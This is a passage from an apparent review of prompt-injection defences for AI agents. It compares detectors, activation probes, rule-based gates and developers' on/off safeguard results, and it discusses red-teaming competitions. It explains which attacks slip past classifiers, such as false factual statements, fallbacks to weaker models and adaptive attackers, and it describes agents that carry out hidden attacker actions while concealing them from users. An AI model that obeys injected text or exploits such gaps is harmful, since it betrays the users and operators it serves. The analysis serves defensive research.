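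Without the detector, the three models had benign utility between 49% and 84%, but with it all three fell to between 34% and 39%. A likely reason is that the detector reads much the same tool results whichever model is running, and so makes much the same tasks impossible. The most capable model therefore loses the most. Yu and colleagues instead attribute Qwen3-32B's loss to its long reasoning, which they say leads to more mistakes when a defence adds complexity. But the model kept a benign utility of 72.16% under another defence, so the detector itself probably accounts for most of the loss.

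Results from *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, fit this explanation. With Protect AI's detector on, none of the twelve models completed more than 1.67% of the tasks, and most had the same score. With PIGuard, which did so well on one of Liu's benchmarks and so badly on another, scores ranged from 1.67% to 18.33%.

The detector's trade-off was even worse against weaker attacks. Without any defence, gpt-oss-120b obeyed only 3.06% of the attacks in another of Yu and colleagues' attack sets. The detector lowered this to 0.11%, but utility under attack fell from 63.22% to 23.81%. For every 100 attacked runs, it prevented about three successful attacks, but users had about 39 fewer tasks completed.

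A defence can lower the ASR without reducing benign utility this much. Yu and colleagues also tested a tool filter, in which a language model chooses the tools a task needs before the agent starts, so that injected text cannot make the agent use any others. With gpt-oss-120b, the ASR was 5.69%, close to the detector's, and benign utility was 64.95%, slightly higher than with no defence. Their own method has a language model extract only the data the agent needs from each tool result, then checks whether what remains triggers a tool call. It brought the ASR to 0.53% or less on all three models. Benign utility was higher than with the detector for gpt-oss-120b, at 48.45%, but lower than with the detector for Llama, at 28.87%.

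### Comparing detectors at the same cost

The threshold affects both ASR and benign utility, so a fair comparison sets every detector to the same utility loss and counts the attacks each one prevents. Meta compared detectors this way on AgentDojo, with the loss held to 3%.

| Detector | Attacks prevented at a 3% loss of utility |
|---|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller model | 78.4% |
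| Prompt Guard 1 | 67.6% |
| Protect AI | 22.2% |
| Deepset | 13.5% |
| LLM Warden | 12.9% |

Protect AI's detector prevented 76–84% of successful attacks in Yu and colleagues' tests, but it could also reduce the number of completed tasks by a third to a half. It prevented 22.2% under Meta's limit. The set-ups differed, and Meta was testing its own product against competitors, but the gap is what one would expect if the detector finds most attacks only at a threshold where it also flags a lot of harmless text.

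The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model did almost as well as the larger one here, though it was clearly worse in Meta's test on labelled jailbreaks. An operator who wants to limit delay might reasonably choose the smaller model for an agent that works in English.

### LlamaFirewall: checking the input and the agent's reasoning

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combined Prompt Guard 2 with a second check, AlignmentCheck. According to Meta's documentation, AlignmentCheck uses a language model, prompted with a few examples, to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request.

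*Cybersecurity for Agents* describes a test on AgentDojo with ten models. Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL* gives the results for each part:

| Defence | ASR | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 17.6% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 7.5% | 57% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 84% |
| Both | 1.75% | 90% |

Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced utility very little. AlignmentCheck lowered the attack success rate much further but needed somewhat more computing. With both running, benign utility fell to 42.7%, which Learnopoly describes as a modest drop.

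Adding Prompt Guard 2 to AlignmentCheck helped less than their separate results might suggest. If the two had missed attacks independently, the ASR with both would have been about 1.2% (17.6% × 0.43 × 0.16). The measured ASR was 1.75%, which suggests that attacks that got past one were more likely than average to get past the other. Prompt Guard 2 may still be worth running, since it takes little compute and can stop some attacks before the agent reads them.

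The 57% for Prompt Guard 2 also differs from the 81.2% in Meta's comparison at a fixed loss of utility, although both tests used AgentDojo. The percentage of attacks a classifier prevents depends on the agent, attacks and threshold used in the test, so the figure can't be interpreted without them. Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production when it released the framework in April 2025, but Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck experimental.

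### Blocking only the attacks that would work

A detector that rejects every injection also rejects the many that the model would have ignored, and the user needlessly loses the result of the task. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by predicting, before the model writes its answer, whether an attack will succeed.

BASIS uses attention weights, and Qin and colleagues credit Attention Tracker as an inspiration. For each attention head, BASIS calculates how much of the attention on the instructions and the outside text goes to the instructions. Two linear probes then read these ratios:

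1. The first probe estimates whether the text contains an injection. Qin and colleagues trained it on clean and attacked texts.
2. The second probe estimates whether the model will follow the injection. They trained it only on attacked texts, after letting the model answer each one and recording whether the attack worked.
3. The system rejects the input only if both scores are above their thresholds.

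For Qwen3-8B, the first probe relied on only about ten attention heads per task, while the second typically used 100 to 300, most of them different. Detecting an injection and following it therefore seem to show up in mostly different attention heads.

The tests covered four text tasks, such as sentiment classification, rather than agents. For sentiment classification, Qin and colleagues wrote six versions of the developer's instructions, which varied in how well they resisted injections, and ran 500 attacked texts with each. The table shows four of the six versions. A needless rejection is a rejected attack that the model would have resisted anyway.

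| Instructions | ASR, no defence | Needless rejections, Protect AI | Needless rejections, BASIS | ASR, Protect AI | ASR, BASIS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Version 0 | 35.6% | 88.8% | 12.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Version 1 | 53.0% | 86.4% | 8.9% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Version 2 | 8.6% | 91.7% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Version 5 | 0.0% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With version 0, the model resisted 322 of the 500 attacks. Protect AI's detector rejected about 286 of those 322 inputs, and BASIS about 40, but BASIS let eight successful attacks through, compared with two for Protect AI's detector. Completing 246 more tasks would be worth six more wrong sentiment labels, but might not be worth six more unauthorised payments. With version 5, no attack worked even without a classifier, so adding one could only reduce the number of completed tasks.

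It is unclear how well results from single-answer tests would carry over to agents. An agent that resists an injection on one turn still has the injected text in its input on the next and could follow it then, a risk these tests can't measure.

There is some evidence that a gate based on an agent's internal state can work with little loss of utility. *The Agent Knew* describes a gate that uses activations to predict unauthorised actions. In 204 attack-free runs on AgentDojo, benign utility was 63.7% both with and without the gate, and the statistical bound allows for a loss of at most about two percentage points. Dong and colleagues' probe-triggered warnings also kept most of the agents' utility, so probes have done better on this measure than Protect AI's text detector.

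### LivePI: a real machine and fixed rules

AgentDojo simulates its applications, but *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran OpenClaw, an agent with broad access to a user's files and accounts, on a real virtual machine. It had working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet, all under the researchers' control. The 169 attacks aimed to steal wallet information, forward a summary of the inbox, switch off the firewall, run an attacker's program or transfer cryptocurrency.

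Without an added defence, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It depended more on how the attack reached the agent than on the model.

| Channel | Attacks per model | ASR across five models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50–100% |
| Local files | 50 | 0–50% |
| Email | 50 | 2–20% |
| Public web notes | 50 | 0–20% |

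The researchers traced the group-chat failures to the software around the model, which labelled messages from anyone in the group as the user's. Correcting the labels would be a more obvious fix than adding a classifier.

The researchers then added two layers of defence. The first searches incoming text for known attack patterns. The second checks each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to review it. Both layers use fixed rules rather than a model that estimates a probability. With GPT-5.3-Codex, successful attacks fell from 46 of 169 to none. During 123 ordinary tasks, the system sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person for review and blocked one.

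A rule that protects a wallet works however the attacker words the injection, which is an advantage over a classifier that looks for suspicious text. But the operator has to know in advance what needs protecting. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules for the kinds of resources that LivePI's attacks target, and they say they are not claiming general protection. They tested the defence with only one model. The 0% result is for both layers together, so it doesn't show how much the text filter contributed.

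The interruption figures are encouraging, but they don't measure benign utility. The nine interrupted calls could have affected at most nine of the 123 tasks, or about 7%. An operator with more sensitive resources would need more rules, which the researchers expect could cause more interruptions.

### Attacks that contain no instruction

The attacks in AgentDojo and LivePI aim to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that make the agent do the user's own task wrongly. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The attack succeeds if the buyer's evidence persuades the agent to refund $1,074.99, even though the agent still issues a refund as the task required.

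Zhang and colleagues count text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, so the same sentence can be an attack under one user request but not another. For example, a buyer has no authority over the amount of a refund, so text from the buyer meant to change that amount is an injection. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, the buyer would be the right source, and a false answer would be misinformation instead.

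The benchmark has 90 cases set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers wrote up to six kinds of attack with the same harmful outcome, each aimed at a different part of the agent's decision, plus one that combined several. They ran five models with and without a defence called DRIFT-isolation, in which a prompted language model reads each tool result and removes anything it flags as an injection. This does the same job as an input-level classifier.

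| What the attack targets | ASR, no defence | ASR, detection and removal | Successful attacks prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's objective | 15.0% | 2.4% | 84% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% | 75% |
| The expected consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% | 80% |
| The available actions | 19.0% | 3.9% | 79% |
| The meaning of an observation | 12.4% | 9.5% | 23% |
| The current state of affairs | 18.6% | 12.1% | 35% |
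| Several of these at once | 21.8% | 14.0% | 36% |

Benign utility was 98.0% with the defence and 95.3% without it. Against attacks on the objective, which are closest to those in earlier benchmarks, the defence's results were about as good as the best on AgentDojo. It did far worse against attacks that misstate what an observation means or what is currently true.

The main reason is that the defence failed to recognise attacks on observations or state. With GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78–85% of attacks on the objective, but only 26–34% of those on observations or state. An injected instruction is easier to recognise because it asks the agent to do something, often something the user never mentioned, whereas a false statement looks like the information the agent was sent to find. For example, a supplier's email about a delivery normally contains a date, and a wrong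 date looks the same as a right one. To catch it, a classifier would have to compare the email with the order record and determine which to trust. A classifier adjusted to flag more factual statements would also flag a lot of ordinary mail.

Attacks on observations and state got past the defence more often, and those that did were about as effective as they were without it. GLM-5 followed 14.4% of them, compared with 10.7% with no defence, while Sonnet followed 10.7%, compared with 13.3%.

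The gap does not seem to come from the wording of a few attacks. When the researchers rewrote the attacks to make them harder for another language model to detect, attacks on the objective were still among the easiest to catch. The rewrites did not target DRIFT-isolation itself, so this was not a full test against an adaptive attacker.

Systems that check the agent's actions either stopped few attacks or left most ordinary tasks unfinished. Zhang and colleagues tested two systems that compare each tool call with a plan or policy for the task. With GLM-5 and Sonnet, these systems blocked at most 9.7% of the harmful calls, because an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. One of them, Progent, left the average ASR at 15.4%, compared with 17.0% for no defence, and lowered benign utility to 74.9%. A stricter system, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and accepts important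 ones only from trusted fields. It reduced the ASR to 1.3%, but the agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own defence, which would miss an attack that only changed who receives a payment. They note that AgentDojo mainly tests unauthorised tool calls, so a low ASR on it is little evidence of protection against this kind of tampering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that classifiers should also check whether a source has the authority to settle the decision its text affects. The classifier would then need to see the user's request, which in many real tasks doesn't specify which source to trust.

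## What developers measure with their safeguards on and off

A company that runs its own model can attack it with the safeguards off and then repeat the test with them on. Outsiders can seldom do this, because the products they use come with the safeguards running. Anthropic has published many such comparisons, covering several models and kinds of agent. They give some idea of how much protection comes from the classifiers and how much from the model's own resistance.

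### The browser extension in November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic tested a Chrome extension that lets its Claude models operate a browser. An automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining methods already known to work. The percentages are shares of the attacks that the model came across.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
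| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards barely lowered the ASR. With Opus 4.5 it fell from 8.0% to 7.6%. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a gap that small could easily be chance. The improved safeguards prevented 80–86% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the model.

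Better classifiers may not explain all of this fall, because Anthropic also changed how the system steers the model after a classifier flags something. Suppose the old classifier already flagged 90% of the attacks that work on Opus 4.5, and 94% of those flagged attacks succeeded anyway because the warning didn't stop the model, giving an ASR of 7.6%. If a better warning cut that 94% to about 8%, the ASR would fall to 1.4% without any change to the classifier. A much better classifier with the same response could also explain a large part of the fall, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

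Going from Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones cut the attack success rate from 10.7% to 1.4%, a factor of 7.6. Improving only the safeguards on Sonnet 4 cut the rate by a factor of 5.4, while switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards cut it by a factor of 1.4. Most of the improvement in this test therefore came from the safeguards.

### Two hundred attempts at the same target

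VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If the February test also had 14, the safeguards protected three of the 11 scenarios that the attacker could otherwise break. With so few scenarios, the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

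Giving the attacker many attempts also makes a classifier's effect harder to see. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. A safeguard that cuts the chance per attempt to 1% prevents 80% of successful attempts, but the attacker still has an 87% chance of at least one success in 200. The safeguard would therefore be of little use against an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, although it would help against one who gets a single try.

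### Three kinds of agent, three attackers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, compares four models on coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic calls its input-level classifiers "prompt injection probes". They inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The three tests use different attackers:

- **Coding.** The attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier models, then ran it on the newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each (8,000 in all).
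- **Computer use.** Shade attacks an agent that works through a graphical interface. There are 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each (2,800 in all), and Gray Swan again tuned the attacker on the scenarios in the test.
- **Browsing.** Professional red-teamers, people hired to find weaknesses, produced the attacks. There are 129 environments with ten attempts each (1,290 in all), chosen so that the model always sees the attack. Ordinary code checks whether it succeeded.

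The browser test compares having no safeguards with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that checks proposed actions. All figures are for models with extended thinking, which reason at length before acting.

| Test | Model | ASR per attempt, off | ASR per attempt, on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
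| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Browsing, auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
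| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, the probes reduced successful attempts by about 70% for three of the four models. For Opus 4.8, successes fell from about 560 to 170 out of 8,000, and for Opus 5 from about 45 to 14. The percentage reduction is nearly the same, but the probes prevented roughly 13 times as many successful attacks on Opus 4.8 because it was much easier to attack without them.

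Mythos 5 is the exception. With the probes on, successful attacks fell only from about 36 to 33, and the number of scenarios the attacker broke rose from 8 to 11. That rise is probably chance, since a probe shouldn't make an attack more likely to work. The lack of any clear fall in successful attacks is harder to attribute to chance, since a 70% reduction would have left about 11. Perhaps the few attacks that worked on Mythos 5 were mostly ones the probes couldn't detect.

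The probes helped less with computer use than with coding. They prevented 28% of successful attempts on Opus 4.8, 35% on Sonnet 5 and 54% on Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure is weak evidence of a stronger effect, because it reflects a fall from about 15 successes to 7, all in a single scenario. Anthropic doesn't explain why the probes helped less with computer use, but it may be because an injection in a screenshot is harder to classify than one in plain text.

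### Which layer protected the browser

Auto mode did far better than the probes did in the other two tests. With Opus 4.8, successful browser attacks fell from about 406 to one. But auto mode combines two classifiers, and Anthropic did not report results for either one alone.

Very different combinations could produce the same result. If the probes stopped 70% of successful attacks, as in the coding test, the action classifier would have to stop about 99% of the rest, but if the probes stopped 99%, it would need to stop only about 75% of the rest. Someone choosing between building an input-level and an output-level classifier would want to know which combination is closer to the truth.

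Anthropic had reported in May 2026, according to VentureBeat, that safeguards cut the ASR for the same model, Opus 4.8, in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. If those safeguards were the probes alone, the probes accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the action classifier stopped most of the few attacks that still succeeded. But it isn't clear that the earlier safeguards were only the probes, and the difference between 0.5% and 0.08% is only about five successful attempts.

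Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently, but testing that would require running the same attacks four times: with neither classifier, with each one alone, and with both.

### What zero successes can exclude

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents Anthropic's measured attack success rate of zero as a possible sign that the biggest security flaw in AI agents has been solved. The result is good evidence, but the true success rate could still be above zero.

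If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that the result does not exclude with 95% confidence. For large n it is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3 / 1,290 ≈ 0.23%

Given the test result, a true rate of 1% is very unlikely, but a rate of 0.2% could quite easily produce no successes. At that rate, a million similar attacks would succeed about 2,000 times.

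However, the attempts were probably not independent, because each environment had ten attempts against the same task and application. If all ten tend to succeed or fail together, the test has closer to 129 independent observations than 1,290, and the upper limit rises to about 2.3%. The realistic limit is between that and the limit for independent attempts, depending on how correlated the results are within each environment.

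By the same arithmetic, the browser test can't rank the best-protected models. With auto mode on, one attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. If the true success rate against both were one in 1,290, each model would still have about a 37% chance of seeing no successful attacks in the test. Across Anthropic's seven auto-mode runs, including those it labelled as having thinking switched off, two of 9,030 attempts succeeded. Combining the runs makes the estimate more precise only for these environments and attacks, since every run used the same 129 environments.

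Even if a test includes more attempts, a new attacker may use attacks unlike those tested. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 0% over 200 attempts in a coding environment in February. In the July coding test, its successor Opus 4.8 had an ASR of 7.03%. The newer model may have been weaker or the test harder, but either way the February result was a poor guide to how a closely related model would do in July.

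### How much comes from the model

Anthropic uses classifiers to protect its models and also trains the models themselves to resist injections. During reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, it places injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. Comparing two models without safeguards gives only a rough measure of what this training adds, because the models also differ in other ways.

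In July's coding test, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 13, while adding probes to Opus 4.8 cut it by a factor of 3.4. The newer model also helped much more than probes in computer use, where the factors were 13 and 1.4. In the browser, auto mode helped more than the newer model, with a factor of roughly 400 compared with 8.5, but the 400 figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single successful attack.

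A newer or more capable model is not always more resistant. Without safeguards, the browser attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, although the two models had similar attack success rates in the coding test. A business that chose its model from the coding results could badly underestimate the risk in the browser. With auto mode on, the gap in the browser test almost disappeared.

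These comparisons may overstate the robustness of the newer models. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on earlier models and then ran it unchanged, so a new model scores better if it merely fails in different ways from its predecessors. The July test could not show whether Opus 5 had become robust in general or only to that attacker.

### When one classifier undoes the work of another

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the coding test on Opus 5 with the original Shade attacker. The attack success rate without probes was 2.68%, almost five times the 0.56% Anthropic had reported in July.

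Anthropic's main change was to count fallbacks. Its products also run classifiers that look for requests for dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology, and when one of these blocks a request, the product can pass it to an older model to answer. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 was easier to attack, so a classifier meant to prevent misuse made prompt injection more likely to succeed.

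Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The cyber classifier sent 95% of Fable 5.1's coding requests to Opus 4.8, and attacks on those succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%. Those 369 were not a random sample, because the classifier had let them through, and they may have contained weaker attacks.

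The same thing happened in a revised browser test with 110 environments. Without auto mode, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 20 of those were against Opus 4.8, which had taken over in only 11% of attempts. That implies an ASR of about 17% in sessions that fell back to Opus 4.8 and just under 1% in those that stayed with Fable 5.1. The only attack that succeeded against auto mode in this test was in the run for the earlier Fable 5, and it also came after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

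A fallback doesn't always raise the attack success rate (ASR). On a set of attacks Gray Swan collected from public competitions, Fable 5.1's ASR was almost the same with a fallback (0.06%) as without one (0.07%). The effect seems to depend on whether the attacks work well against the older model, as those in the coding and browser tests did. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Until that work is done, testing the main model alone would overstate how safe the product is.

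Some results were also corrected in September, after Gray Swan found that runs of the Claude 5 models labelled as having thinking off had used it. Anthropic had reported an ASR of 0.39% for Opus 5 on computer use without thinking. With the setting fixed and fallbacks counted, the ASR was 3.57%, and the probes lowered it only to 3.29%.

### A stronger attacker

For the September card, Gray Swan also trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It attacked the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. The first two columns of figures are for the original attacker and the last two are for the new one. All figures are attack success rates per attempt, with thinking on and fallbacks counted.

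| Model | Original, probes off | Original, probes on | Stronger, probes off | Stronger, probes on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

With the new attacker, Opus 5 went from being one of the more robust models to the easiest of the four to attack. Fallbacks contributed, but Anthropic found that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Much of its apparent resistance in coding therefore applied only to the original attacker, which partly answers the question the July test left open.

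The probes lost less of their effectiveness against the stronger attacker than the model did. They prevented 80% of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5, compared with 85% of the original attacker's. But nearly one in five of the stronger attacker's attempts still succeeded with the probes on, and it broke all 40 scenarios at least once.

For Sonnet 5, the probes prevented 71% of the original attacker's successes but only 19% of the stronger attacker's. With thinking off, the figure was 7%, with the ASR falling from 40.30% to 37.51%. Anthropic doesn't explain why the same kind of safeguard helped Opus 5 so much more than Sonnet 5. Perhaps Sonnet 5 already resisted the attacks that the probes could recognise, leaving mainly the ones they missed. That would fit the results with thinking on, where the two models have similar ASRs with the probes running. It fits less well with the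 37.51%, which is about twice the rate for Opus 5 with the same probes. How the model responds to a flag may also matter.

Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test rather than a measure of ordinary use. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and could try each one 200 times. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make discovery more likely. This is a fair reason not to read 18.21% as a programmer's daily risk, but it applies less well to attacks at scale. As Anthropic points out, someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, making many attempts without repeatedly targeting any one person.

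Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Its summary also reports that, in at least some settings, the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved too. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors to the 5.1 models, so the September figures describe models that Anthropic has since upgraded.

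### What the probes read, and what the attackers knew

In its accounts of the injection tests, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the prompt injection probes read the text or the model's activations. The name "probe" suggests that they read activations, like the classifier Anthropic uses in Constitutional Classifiers++. The results are evidence about a classifier at the input stage, but they can't show whether activation probes work better than text classifiers.

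Whether the attackers could adapt to the probes matters more. Anthropic describes an attacker that refines its attacks by interacting with a model, and says Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on earlier Claude models. It does not describe training the attacker to get past the probes. Red-teamers developed the attacks for the September browser test against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them against the newer models. With auto mode on, the test therefore measured how well the safeguards stop attacks developed to beat a particular model.

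The on/off figures probably overstate how well the safeguards would work against an attacker who could adapt to them as well as to the models. It is hard to say by how much, because the stronger version of Shade was better at attacking the models but, going by Anthropic's description, had no more information about the probes than the weaker one.

Anthropic also does not report, for these tests, what share of harmless tool results the probes flag or what share of ordinary tasks the agents complete with the probes on. If Anthropic had set a low threshold, the tables would show the lower attack success but not the extra false positives. The false-positive rate that Anthropic gives for auto mode's action classifier comes from a different test.

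### What other developers publish

Meta's LlamaFirewall results on AgentDojo are the closest counterpart to Anthropic's. Meta tested each classifier alone and both together, a comparison missing from Anthropic's browser test, and also measured benign utility. The evidence is weaker in other respects because AgentDojo uses fixed attacks and simulated applications. Anthropic tested its agents inside the software of a real product, Claude Cowork, and used an attacker trained for the task in its coding and computer-use tests.

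OpenAI reports less about what its classifiers add. VentureBeat found that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in one section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services such as a user's email. OpenAI gives a robustness score, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100% gives something like an ASR, but a single score can't show how much of the protection came from a classifier. OpenAI does measure one classifier separately, the reviewer in its coding agent, but those results don't show how many attacks would have succeeded without it.

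Google has described the design of its defences in more detail than their effect. Parker's account of Chrome, for example, doesn't include how much Chrome's classifiers change the attack success rate. In a 2025 paper, Shi and colleagues at Google also studied defences for Gemini against indirect injection.

Microsoft combines several methods, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It hardens the operator's instructions, marks outside text so the model can distinguish it (spotlighting), and runs the Prompt Shields classifier. It has also developed FIDES, which controls where information from untrusted sources can flow and so doesn't depend on recognising an attack. PYMNTS gives no attack success rate for any of these, and Abdelnabi and colleagues tested Prompt Shields only on labelled data.

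Even if every company published on/off figures, ranking the companies by them would be unreliable, because a difference between two companies' figures could easily come from the attackers they chose. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.68% against one attacker and 90.93% against another, in the same 40 scenarios and with the same number of attempts. Comparisons within a single test, where only the safeguards change, are much more reliable.

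## Public competitions, outside tests and live systems

A developer that tests its own safeguards also chooses the attackers. Anyone can enter a public competition, and once a product is on sale, outsiders can attack it however they like. Outsiders often find weaknesses that nobody had planned for, but it is harder to tell from their attacks how much a classifier helped.

### A competition with the classifiers switched off

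Gray Swan, the company that built the Shade attacker, also runs a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week round with $40,000 in prizes. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

The 41 scenarios involved agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's action and then gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it. In the example of the supplier's email, creating the Pancake day event would have counted only if the assistant's summary didn't mention it.

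Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. In the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, contestants broke Opus at least once in 13 and Gemini in all 37. The per-attempt rates are lower than the share of attempts that did harm, because the secrecy rule excludes attacks that the assistant carried out but revealed in its answer. Gemini carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer revealed the attack in nearly half of those cases.

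These rates measure only the models' own resistance. Some companies that sell access to models run classifiers by default, and the organisers asked them to turn these off. The rates also don't apply to ordinary use. Contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That claim may be too strong, because contestants hadn't run out of attacks that worked, and successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts.

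The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of those collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A classifier tested on a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one could therefore show a low attack success rate even if it did nothing.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had repeated the competition several times by August 2026. The report also describes a new public bounty for attacks on production agents. If those agents keep their usual classifiers on, the bounty will test attacks against agents protected by classifiers, which the competition did not.

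### A contest against known classifiers

An earlier contest, LLMail-Inject, did include classifiers. Microsoft researchers and others ran it in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, and 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. Each contestant emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised email (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). At the fourth level, the assistant's email also had to contain a confidential figure from another message.

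The organisers told contestants which defence they faced and how it worked, gave feedback on every attempt and didn't penalise failures. They set each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless items in their calibration data. The table shows results from the first phase at the fourth level. The success figures are for GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two models in the contest. Spotlighting marks outside text for the model and is not a classifier.

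| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text classifier (Prompt Shields) | 60.0% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – |
| Activation probe (TaskTracker) | 44.0% | 165 |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% | 535 |
| All four together | 16.6% | – |

The table shows that the activation probe was harder to beat than the text classifier, and that combining defences helped a lot. The averages are only a rough guide because the number of attempts varied enormously between teams. The contest also had no undefended level, so the table can't show how many teams each classifier stopped.

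After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool, including some that a detector had originally caught. The language-model judge flagged 99.4% of them, yet almost a third of teams had beaten it at the fourth level. A team could keep trying until one attack succeeded, whereas the detection rate is an average over many attacks, including ones written against other defences.

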